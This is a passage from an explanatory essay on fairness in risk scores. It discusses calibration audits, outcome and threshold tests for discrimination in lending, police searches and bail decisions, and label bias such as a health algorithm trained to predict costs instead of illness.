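Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend testing calibration with a regression of outcomes on risk scores and group membership, much as Flores and colleagues did for COMPAS. The area score passes this test because the coefficient on race is exactly zero. Adding income to the regression would reveal the problem with the score.

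In effect, the auditor would be testing for sufficiency with income in place of race. A defender could also demand calibration for every combination of the features the bank knows. A score that met this demand would equal the true risk, so there would be no information left to withhold. But this concedes most of Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument, because the demand is now for accuracy, and comparing the races at each score is only a small part of it.

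Recent work on auditing makes such checks more practical. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) proposes a method that searches for subgroups whose outcomes differ from their predictions. It can reveal errors that offset each other in a broader group, as they do in the South, where the area score is 15 points too high for half the applicants and 15 points too low for the rest. The paper tests the method on APACHE IVa, a score of how ill intensive-care patients are, treating the score as a black box. An auditor could therefore use the method without the bank's code, but would still need the applicants' features.

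Even then, an audit that finds no disparity may mean little. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on audits of clinical risk models, gives three possible explanations for such a result: there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small for the test to detect anything. The printed output looks the same in each case. An auditor who compared the redlining bank's scores only by race would have examined the wrong feature.

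Auditors of real lenders may not have access to the score. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) is an audit of a financial technology company that withheld its risk score. The researchers had data on applicants and loan outcomes, and they built a substitute score from the applicant data, leaving out race and gender. The substitute was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but considerably understated the risk of black borrowers.

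This gives some indication of what a model without race would do with those data, but it can't show whether the lender's own model ignored part of them. The researchers therefore also compared default rates among borrowers with similar interest rates, since a lender should charge more as its estimate of the risk rises. Interest rates could also serve as a rough substitute for the missing score in a test for withheld information. If income still predicted default among borrowers who paid the same rate, the lender would need to explain why its rates didn't fully reflect income.

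The hardest data to get are the outcomes of people whom the bank refused. A bank that has never lent in the South has no repayment records from there, so an auditor can't use its files to show that half of the people there are safe borrowers, or even to confirm that the area score is calibrated there. An auditor who knows borrowers' incomes could still discover from the northern loans that the bank ignores a useful predictor, because borrowers with the same 10% score would default at rates of 5% or 15% depending on their income. To measure how this affects people in the South, the auditor would need records from a competitor that lends there, or a trial in which the bank made some loans that it would normally refuse based on the score.

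## Whether equal predictive value can reveal a prejudiced decision-maker

Economists have long used predictive parity to look for prejudice in people who may use no score, such as loan officers, police officers and bail judges. Their outcome test compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be right. For police searches, this measure is the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband. If a search is treated as a positive prediction, the hit rate is its positive predictive value, so equal hit rates across groups are a form of predictive parity.

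### From loans to police searches

The simplest test for prejudice, called a benchmark test, compares decision rates. But if a bank approves black applicants less often than white applicants, the reason may be prejudice or a difference in creditworthiness, and an outsider rarely has all the information the loan officer had. Gary Becker proposed the outcome test to get around this problem. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, summarise his argument that without prejudice, minority borrowers should repay as often as white borrowers, even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank seems to be lending only to exceptionally qualified minority applicants.

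A police search is a burden rather than a benefit, so a lower success rate, not a higher one, suggests bias against a group. If searches of black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to need less evidence to search a black driver.

The same reasoning appears in work on algorithms. In *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, Hertweck and Heitz (2021) write that people might take equal repayment rates among accepted women and men as proof that a lender's decisions are not systematically biased.

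A decision-maker's standard is a threshold, the probability of finding contraband at which an officer starts to search, whereas the hit rate is an average over everyone the officer searches. In 2001 the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd published a model in which the threshold and the hit rate are equal. Drivers weigh the gain from carrying contraband against the risk of getting caught, and officers weigh the value of a find against the cost of a search.

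Suppose officers think a search is worthwhile if the chance of a find is at least 30%. If half of the young men in old cars carried contraband, officers would search them at every opportunity, and many of them would stop carrying it. If only 10% carried it, officers would leave them alone, and more of them would start carrying it again. The share who carry contraband therefore settles at 30%, as it does for every other type of driver whom officers search, so the hit rate equals the threshold. If officers were willing to search black drivers at a 20% chance of a find, the hit rate for black drivers would fall to 20%, so equal hit rates would show that the officers were not prejudiced.

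Testing for prejudice by comparing search success rates relies on a model with strong assumptions. Simoiu and colleagues cite Robin Engel and Rob Tillyer's objection that the model requires drivers and officers to be rational and every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. The model also implies that no visible sign predicts which searches will succeed. In data from North Carolina, however, searches based on seeing suspected contraband succeeded 52% of the time, far more often than searches made for other reasons.

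### How an average can hide the threshold

Without such an equilibrium, hit rates can be equal even when police apply a double standard. In a hypothetical example, police search white drivers whose risk is at least 50% and black drivers whose risk is at least 30%.

| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a search | 50% | 30% |
| Risk of the drivers searched | all 60% | half 40%, half 80% |
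| Hit rate | 60% | 60% |

Police search black drivers with a 40% risk but never white drivers with the same risk. The outcome test doesn't detect this because police also search black drivers with an 80% risk, which makes the hit rate for black drivers 60%, the same as for white drivers. If the police adopted a threshold of 50% for everyone, the only black drivers they searched would be those with an 80% risk. The hit rates would then be 80% for black drivers and 60% for white drivers, and the outcome test would wrongly suggest prejudice against white drivers.

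Ian Ayres discussed this problem in detail in 2002 under the name infra-marginality. An officer's threshold for searching shows only in marginal cases, the people whose risk is just high enough for a search. An average over everyone searched also includes people well above the threshold, and groups can differ there for reasons unrelated to the officer's standard.

Simoiu and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either 1% or 50%. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. The hit rates are 75% for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, which looks like prejudice against black drivers, although the officers apply the same standard to both groups. For the same reason, a single cut-off on a calibrated score gave positive predictive values of 75% and 60% in an earlier example.

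Looking at search rates as well does not always help. Simoiu and colleagues describe two situations with identical search and hit rates for "red" and "blue" drivers.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Search rate | 71% | 64% |
| Hit rate | 39% | 44% |
| Threshold in the first situation | 30% | 35% |
| Threshold in the second situation | 30% | 25% |

Police search red drivers more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, so both tests point to discrimination against red drivers. That conclusion is correct in the first situation, but in the second the police actually discriminate against blue drivers, whose risks are more spread out. This spread makes it easier for officers to rule out innocent blue drivers, which lowers their search rate, and to pick out guilty ones, which raises their hit rate.

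Simoiu and colleagues consider the second situation ordinary. For instance, innocent members of a minority who expect unfair treatment may act nervously, which makes them harder to tell apart from the guilty.

### Estimating thresholds in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues therefore developed a threshold test, which tries to estimate the thresholds directly. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops that North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments made between 2009 and 2014. The test assumes that an officer judges each driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches if it is above a threshold, which may depend on the driver's race and the department. It also assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution in each group. A beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 defined by two numbers, here one for the average and one for the spread.

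With four racial groups and 100 departments, the model has 400 curves, each described by two numbers, and 400 thresholds, for a total of 1,200 unknowns. The data provide only 800 numbers, a search rate and a hit rate for each group in each department. The model therefore builds each curve from one component for race and another for department, which reduces the unknowns to 606. This assumes that the risks of black and white drivers differ in much the same way in every department.

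| | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Both the outcome test and the threshold test point to discrimination against black and Hispanic drivers. The tests give different results for Asian drivers, whose hit rate is six points below that of white drivers but whose estimated threshold is about the same. The gap between black and white drivers is much clearer in the thresholds than in the hit rates. The hit rate for white drivers is more than twice their estimated threshold, whereas the two would be equal in the model by Knowles and colleagues.

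The tests also give different results within individual departments. Search rates and hit rates both indicated discrimination against black drivers in 57 departments, but they conflicted in 42. The threshold test found a lower threshold for black drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

In Raleigh, police searched 4% of the black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, with hit rates of 16% and 13%. By the outcome test, Raleigh's officers were prejudiced against white drivers. The threshold test estimated search thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which indicates prejudice against black drivers instead. According to the model, stopped black drivers were more likely to have a high risk of carrying contraband, which raised their hit rate despite the lower threshold.

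Simoiu and colleagues cannot be certain which result is right, but they prefer their own. They point out that in Raleigh, searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops where the driver was black, which would explain the extra high-risk cases. They also argue that prejudice against white drivers would contradict earlier research. This second argument is weaker because it judges a test partly by whether the test gives the expected answer.

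The statewide pattern held in several checks. Some searches, such as those of people on probation, legally require less evidence. When Simoiu and colleagues excluded such searches as best they could, the thresholds were 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers. They also replaced race with the day of the week, and the test correctly found little difference between days. But this check is fairly easy to pass, because infra-marginality is a problem only when groups have different spreads of risk, and people stopped on Tuesdays and Fridays probably have similar ones.

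They could not check whether officers suspected black and Hispanic drivers of more serious offences, which might justify a lower threshold. The results also depend on the assumed shape of the risk curves, a criticism Goel himself later made. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) write that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine its estimates.

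### Bail judges and marginal defendants

Researchers can study marginal cases more directly when courts assign defendants to bail judges more or less at random. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used this approach in 2018. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 comparable white defendants. The stricter judge releases 700, of whom 140 commit misconduct, meaning that they miss a court date or are arrested again. The more lenient judge releases 720, of whom 148 commit misconduct. If the lenient judge releases everyone the stricter judge would, the 20 extra defendants account for the 8 extra cases of misconduct, so the misconduct rate among marginal white defendants is 40%. If the same calculation gave 25% for black defendants, the judges would seem to require a lower risk from black defendants than from white defendants before releasing them.

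This avoids infra-marginality, but it relies on the assumption that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would release. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, ask the more basic question of whether a difference in misconduct rates between marginal black and white defendants would show prejudice, even if researchers knew those rates perfectly.

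Equal predictive value might not reveal a prejudiced decision-maker if judges consider anything besides the risk of misconduct. Suppose a judge tolerates a risk of up to 40% for defendants who would lose a job if detained, and up to 20% for everyone else. The judge ignores race, and half of the defendants of each race have jobs.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| With a job (limit 40%) | risks close to 40%, some released | risk 10%, all released |
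| Without a job (limit 20%) | risk 60%, all detained | risks close to 20%, some released |

The marginal white defendants all have jobs and a risk of about 40%, while the marginal black defendants are all unemployed and have a risk of about 20%. The test would indicate prejudice against black defendants, even though the judge would treat defendants with the same risk and job status alike. Canay and colleagues prove that the test can also fail to detect prejudice in a judge who is prejudiced, or indicate prejudice against the wrong race.

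They show that the test is valid if each judge's cut-off varies only with the defendant's race. This demanding condition rules out judges who consider the severity of likely misconduct, who dislike defendants with a certain accent, or who are more prejudiced against darker-skinned black defendants than lighter-skinned ones. It also rules out errors in predicting or recording misconduct that vary with any trait other than race. Such a factor can invalidate the test even if it is equally common in both races, as the example shows.

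Canay and colleagues point out that researchers can partly check this condition. If it holds, marginal defendants should have higher misconduct rates the more lenient the judge, because more lenient judges release riskier defendants. The rates that Arnold, Dobbie and Yang estimated do not appear to rise steadily with leniency.

The working paper *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* defends a narrower use of the test. It defines bias as a departure from accurately predicting the outcome that the judge must by law consider. By that definition, the judge in the example is biased, because the decision to release someone does not depend only on the risk of misconduct. So unequal rates among marginal defendants can show that a judge is not deciding solely by accurate predictions of misconduct, without showing that the reason is prejudice against black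 people.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) compares release rates for black and white defendants in New York City who have the same misconduct potential, meaning whether they would commit misconduct if released. This comparison holds the outcome fixed, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done, but the calculation needs only the average risk in each group. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 black defendants, and 56 of the 70 commit no misconduct. If the average risk of black defendants is 30%, about 70 of the 100 would have committed no misconduct if released. The judge released 56 of them, or about 80%. The same calculation for white defendants gives a rate to compare with this one. If a judge released almost everyone, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the average risk.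 As no such judge exists, Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from the most lenient judges.

They found that judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than black defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 4.2 points, or 62% of the total. By their most conservative estimate, 87% of judges treated such defendants differently by race. The results depend on near-random assignment, on the extrapolation, and on having correctly identified what judges are legally supposed to prevent.

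Different base rates can create a gap like the 4.2 points even under a single threshold, as with COMPAS's error rates, so the gap does not measure prejudice. To separate the causes, Arnold and colleagues added a model of how judges differ in their preferences and in their skill at predicting misconduct. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race as a clue to risk. The finding of prejudice therefore depends on this second model and its extra assumptions.

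### Combining decision rates with outcomes

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test that requires only decision rates and outcomes. In lending, it points to discrimination against a group that has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. If only one of these holds, the test is inconclusive.

A positive result is provably correct if, among applicants with a given chance of repaying, the share who are black either never falls or never rises as that chance increases. One group's chances of repaying are then shifted upwards compared with the other's along the whole scale.

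The proof starts from the assumption that a bank's threshold for black applicants is no higher than its threshold for white applicants. If black applicants are the group more likely to repay, a larger share of them passes any given threshold, so their approval rate cannot be lower. If white applicants are the group more likely to repay, those above any given threshold repay at least as often as black applicants above it. A lower threshold for black applicants would only add weaker borrowers, so the black repayment rate cannot be higher. In either case, at least one of the two warning signs is absent, so a bank that shows both must be using a higher threshold for black applicants.

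The condition can fail when one group's risks are easier to tell apart than the other's. An earlier version of the paper, Gaebler and Goel (2024), gives an example in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test indicates discrimination against the second group, although there is none. The test would also give the wrong result in the second situation with red and blue drivers.

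So would the two banks from the redlining example, the honest one that used income and the one that ignored it.

| | Honest bank, black / white | Redlining bank, black / white |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% / 90% | 20% / 80% |
| Repayment rate | 93.3% / 90.6% | 90% / 90% |

The honest bank approves fewer black applicants and they repay more often, so it fails the test. The redlining bank has equal repayment rates, so its result is inconclusive. With equal numbers of black and white applicants, black applicants make up 50% of those with a 5% risk of default, 20% of those with a 15% risk and 80% of those with a 35% risk. Their share falls and then rises as risk increases, which violates the condition.

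Gaebler and Goel argue that real data usually come close to satisfying this condition. They estimated risks for online loans, COMPAS defendants, police stops of pedestrians and law students taking the bar exam, and the condition held approximately in all four. When they simulated decisions with those risks, a positive result was almost always correct, while the ordinary outcome test often pointed to discrimination against the group that the decisions favoured. The risk estimates are approximate; for example, repayment records exist only for people who received loans.

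They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California police agencies made in 2022. In 33 agencies, officers searched black people more often than white people and found contraband less often. The same was true of Hispanic people in 32 agencies. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested prejudice against white people, compared with black people, in about a third of the agencies.

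Gaebler and Goel could not check their condition in the California data because officers recorded many details only when they made a search, so they rely on the similar data about pedestrian stops. The test does not measure how large a double standard is, and it can miss a moderate one when base rates differ widely. It would be inconclusive in the example where both hit rates are 60%.

### Equal information and equal standards

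An auditor can test whether a score is equally informative for every group by comparing the outcomes of people with the same score. To check whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to every group, the auditor instead compares the decisions made about people with the same risk. Predictive parity compares the outcomes of people who received the same decision, so it does not directly answer either question.

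A court can apply a score that satisfies sufficiency unequally, and it can also apply the same cut-off to everyone using a score that overstates one group's risk, as in Long's detention example. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe both analysed the scores, but neither side's figures showed whether Broward County's judges treated black and white defendants alike when they had the same score.

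*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering the second question directly. Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. After a stop, officers could frisk people they believed to be carrying a weapon. They used about a million of the stops to train a model that estimates the risk of a weapon from what officers wrote on their forms. They then compared frisk rates at equal estimated risk in the other 1.2 million stops.

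Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Among people at equal risk of having a weapon, the gap was larger, about 15 percentage points for both minorities, because the white people stopped had a weapon more often but officers frisked them less. A conventional regression that adjusts for everything on the form gives a gap of only 3 to 4 points. Jung and colleagues consider this too small, because the regression treats entries such as "furtive movements" as legitimate reasons for a frisk even though they predict weapons poorly.

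This approach assumes that the estimated risks are close to the true ones. But the forms leave out some of what officers saw, and only frisks reveal whether somebody had a weapon. To see how much this could matter, Jung and colleagues removed 20 important items from the data, which changed the estimated risks by an average of 0.7 percentage points. With errors of that size, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points.

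The New York data also cast doubt on the idea that officers use a threshold. Only 1.7% of frisks found a weapon, yet officers frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people. They frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk black people, but the order reversed at high risk, so the data do not show that officers held one of these two groups to a lower standard throughout. The gap between white people and the two minorities appeared at every level of risk, but it need not come from hostility. Officers who overestimated the importance of furtive movements could also have produced it.

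To settle whether a decision-maker applies one standard, researchers would need a record of what the decision-maker knew about everyone, including the people left alone, and outcomes for a random sample of those left alone. In the 60% example, such data would reveal the white drivers at 40% whom police never search. Researchers would also need to know which aims are legitimate, because a judge who gives weight to jobs can look prejudiced if researchers count only misconduct. Random searches would be harder to justify than the trial loans that could expose a redlining bank.

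Another approach does not use outcomes. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* compares stops of the same driver by officers who recorded the driver's race differently, to test whether police are more likely to search a driver they perceive as Hispanic than one they perceive as white. This controls for lasting differences between drivers, though a driver's behaviour may still vary from stop to stop.

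The second question is much easier to answer when an automated lender keeps every applicant's score and the threshold it used, because an auditor can read the standard from the records instead of inferring it from repayment rates.

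## Whether the recorded outcome can be trusted

To test a score for sufficiency, an auditor compares it with a record of what people later did. But records can be wrong. A court's files show whom the police arrested again, and some people who commit crimes escape arrest. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group, the files exaggerate that group's share of crime, and a score can match the files perfectly while misleading judges. This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs by group. (A "label" is the outcome that developers train a model to predict.)

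### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose that two groups each contain 100 people with a 60% chance of committing a crime and 100 with a 30% chance, so 90 people in each group offend. Police arrest 80% of the offenders in group A and 40% of those in group B, and they never arrest an innocent person. A model trained on plenty of arrest data gives each person a score equal to their chance of arrest.

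| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of people with a 60% chance of offending | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Score of people with a 30% chance of offending | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Average score | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Share who offend | 45% | 45% |

This score is calibrated for arrests within groups. Police arrest 24% of the people who score 0.24 in each group. But 30% of the people with that score in group A offend, compared with 60% of those in group B. A court that detained everyone with a score of at least 0.20 would detain all of group A and half of group B.

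All the scores underestimate offending, because some offenders escape arrest. A court that knew the overall rate of offending could correct for this by multiplying every score by 5/3. The average would then be 60% in group A and 30% in group B, which overstates offending by 15 percentage points in the heavily policed group and understates it by 15 in the other. The court couldn't detect this error from scores, groups and arrests alone, because they would look the same if group A offended twice as often and police treated everyone alike.

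A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows the same pattern. For one group, the model stayed calibrated to the biased label as the bias grew, but became less calibrated to the true label.

Comparing error rates, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, has the same problem, because those rates come from the same arrest records. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that a classifier with equal error rates on faulty labels can have unequal ones on the correct labels.

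The harm from a biased label depends partly on the model's inputs. A model can reproduce a difference in policing between groups only if its inputs at least partly reveal group membership. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which label bias did the most damage in data sets whose other features strongly revealed group membership. In the COMPAS data, where those features revealed it only weakly, even the largest bias tested did not significantly change the fairness measure.

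### ASTROLABE and SEXTANT

The philosopher Clinton Castro, in *Just Machines*, uses two imaginary risk tools to argue that calibration, by which he means sufficiency, is neither necessary for fairness nor enough for it. ASTROLABE labels defendants as low or high risk before trial. Its figures are the same as in the opening example of two groups of 300 people. Police rearrest black and white defendants with the same label equally often, but the false positive rate is one in three for black defendants and one in nine for white defendants. (Castro gives 2/15 and 1/15, but those are shares of all defendants.)

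Castro says that police arrest black people more often for crimes that both races commit at the same rate, and that ASTROLABE therefore overpredicts reoffending by black defendants. He considers the tool a clear example of unfairness, even though it satisfies sufficiency for rearrest.

SEXTANT adjusts ASTROLABE's results for the difference in policing, so that its scores track reoffending more closely. In the example with groups A and B, such a tool would give scores of 0.60 and 0.30 in both groups. Among people who score 0.60, police would arrest 48% in group A and 24% in group B, so the tool would fail a sufficiency test based on arrests. Castro thinks few people would call it unfair for that reason.

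A defender of sufficiency can accept both verdicts, because SEXTANT satisfies sufficiency for reoffending and ASTROLABE doesn't. Castro notes that ASTROLABE passes only when people measure calibration in the usual way, by rearrest rates. His cases are therefore a strong objection to citing arrest data as proof that a tool is fair, as Northpointe did. But they don't show that a score can be fair while violating sufficiency for the outcome that matters.

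Castro argues that accurate records would not be enough to make a tool fair. He distinguishes the rule a tool uses to sort people from the "ultimate rule" it is meant to carry out. Sufficiency and equal error rates test for what he calls formal fairness, which means applying a rule equally and impartially, but they don't test whether the ultimate rule is just. He imagines a community that wants to save money by predicting who will be rearrested. Its arrest records contain no errors for that purpose, since rearrest is what it wants to predict. But if uneven policing is the reason for high black arrest rates, the rule "label as high risk those who would be rearrested" is itself unfair, however evenly the tool applies it.

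On this view, Northpointe's reply in the COMPAS dispute didn't address whether uneven policing caused the tool's unequal false positives, and ProPublica still had to explain why the inequality was unfair in that setting. Castro does find the two measures useful together, because if a calibrated tool has unequal false positive rates, the groups probably differ in some underlying way. That is a serious concern when the tool also places burdens on the group that is already worse off.

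### A health score that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a real case of label bias at an American hospital, which had records of both the outcome a model predicted and something closer to the outcome that mattered. The model was a commercial tool that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

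The sample consisted of 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used insurance claims from one year to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next, and it did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

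The score nearly met the version of sufficiency that compares averages when the outcome was cost. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score failed badly when the outcome was health, since black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

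This happened because the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. They had fewer operations in hospital and fewer visits to specialists, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, because all the patients were insured.

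To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model could only estimate in advance.

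In a more practical experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label. They trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on a third of the data. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share who are black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
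| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive and sick patients, but the share of black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The harm of using cost as the label therefore did not show up in ordinary measures of accuracy.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

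This study supports Castro's complaint about records, but it also shows that sufficiency can help detect bias. Obermeyer and colleagues defined bias as a difference in average outcomes between black and white patients with the same score, which is a violation of sufficiency. Checking for this difference exposed the problem once they used health instead of cost as the outcome. Their measure of health is imperfect too, because doctors can record only the conditions they diagnose. If black patients more often go undiagnosed, the real gap is larger.

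### What followed the study

The tool's maker repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and Obermeyer's team then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to put further improvements into a future version of the tool.

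Another developer, Milliman (2020), tested its models for racial bias with similar measures. Those models leave out past costs so that patients who received too much care because of poor treatment don't get inflated scores. Public insurers face a related problem when they pay private health plans more for patients expected to cost more. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) describes research finding that changes to Medicare's formulas could reduce racial and ethnic disparities without disrupting the payment system.

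Leaving out features can help even when the label stays the same. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) trained two models to predict future costs, using synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the real ones. One model used 150 features and the other only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. Whatever the size of the programme, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more black patients.

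Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and living there has little effect on whether someone commits crime. The person under heavier policing probably committed fewer crimes to get the same record, and so is less likely to offend again but more likely to be rearrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime. More generally, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that developers should leave out a feature if, among people otherwise alike in the data, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs.

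An auditor could expose a redlining bank by looking for relevant information it ignored, but a biased outcome record complicates this test. Ignoring income was suspicious because the bank cared about repayment and had records of it. If the recorded outcome is biased, an auditor could find that an unused feature predicts it and wrongly conclude that the developer should have used that feature.

### Accurate records of an unfair process

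Sometimes the record is accurate but injustice helped produce the outcome. In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2022) define a bias as a direct causal effect that is unjustified, and a disparity as any causal effect, direct or indirect, that includes a bias. Whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that can't be answered with data.

In Traag and Waltman's example, racial bias affects people's incomes, and incomes determine their credit card limits. A model predicts the limits from income alone. Its predictions match income so closely that, given the prediction, race adds almost no information about the limit, so sufficiency holds. Suppose an employer pays a white worker $50,000 and an equally good black worker $40,000, and card issuers set limits at a fifth of income. The model correctly predicts limits of $10,000 and $8,000. But the $2,000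 difference comes from the employer's discrimination, so the prediction is unfair by Traag and Waltman's definition. Grazioso and colleagues likewise warn that models trained on historical records may inherit past disadvantage even when nobody intends to discriminate.

Traag and Waltman also give the opposite case. In their example, people of different religions have different tastes in music, which affect whether they play the piano. A model that predicts taste from piano playing fails sufficiency, because religion still provides information about taste even when piano playing is known, but nothing in the process is unjust. They conclude that the criterion can't distinguish fair predictions from unfair ones. They reject separation for the same reason. If racial bias affects who gets a job, a model can predict employment with equal error rates across races and still reproduce that bias.

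Defenders of sufficiency can reply that a score may describe present risk accurately even if past injustice produced that risk. A lender needs to know whether a borrower can repay, and someone who earns less because of discrimination still has less money to repay with. Inflating that person's score wouldn't raise their pay, and it might leave them with a debt they couldn't afford.

The health study strengthens this reply. If discrimination has made black patients sicker, a model that accurately predicts illness carries a racial disparity in Traag and Waltman's sense, and so counts as unfair. Yet that model would direct more care to the patients whom injustice has harmed, and hiding the difference in illness would direct care away from them. Whether an inherited disparity is objectionable seems to depend on how people use the score.

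Traag and Waltman partly agree in their own policy advice, arguing that the right remedy depends on where the bias enters. In the credit example, it enters when wages are set, so changing how card issuers set limits would leave the original injustice in place. But the reply does not excuse every use of an accurate score. A court that detains people because past injustice has raised their risk harms them further, and sufficiency does not test whether that is acceptable.

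### Outcomes that nobody sees

Records can also mislead because they lack outcomes for people whom a court detained or a bank refused. This gap, called the selective labels problem, already hampered audits of the redlining bank. It affects any test of sufficiency or separation, but not tests of independence, which don't use outcomes.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have the same score. In each group, half have a 60% risk of reoffending and half have a 20% risk, so the true rate is 40% in both, and sufficiency holds at that score. Judges interview the defendants in group A and release only the lower-risk half, but they release everyone in group B. The court's records then show reoffending rates of 20% and 40% for the released defendants. An auditor would report a gap of 20 percentage points that came entirely from the judges' decisions.

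The distortion can also hide a real difference between groups. If the two halves of group A had risks of 80% and 40%, group A's true rate would be 60%, against 40% in group B. Releasing only the safer half of group A would make both recorded rates 40%, and the score would appear to satisfy sufficiency.

The simplest approach is to evaluate the score only on people with known outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that this can be highly misleading, especially for measures of fairness. It doesn't distort the results at a given score if the people released are typical of everyone in their group with that score, which is plausible when decisions depend on the score alone. But if a score threshold determines who is released, there are no outcomes for scores past it.

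A second approach is to train a model on the known outcomes and use it to fill in the missing ones, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes. This works only if released and detained people who look alike in the data really are alike. In the example they aren't, because the judges learned something in the interviews that the data don't contain. Loans pose a further difficulty because a refused applicant never has a chance to repay or default. The missing outcome is whether the applicant would have repaid if the bank had made the loan.

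### Choosing an outcome less open to bias

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that label bias has no easy solution, and note that developers often try to reduce it by predicting outcomes less prone to it. In criminal justice, that usually means predicting arrests for violent crime. Police have wide discretion over arrests for drug and traffic offences, and ample evidence shows that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these offences. Officers have much less discretion over arrests for violent crime.

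In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined whether arrests for violent crimes are a reliable measure of offending. They used police records of nearly 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender, and calculated how often police arrested the offender.

| | White offenders | Black offenders |
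|---|---|---|
| All violent offences | 56% | 42% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

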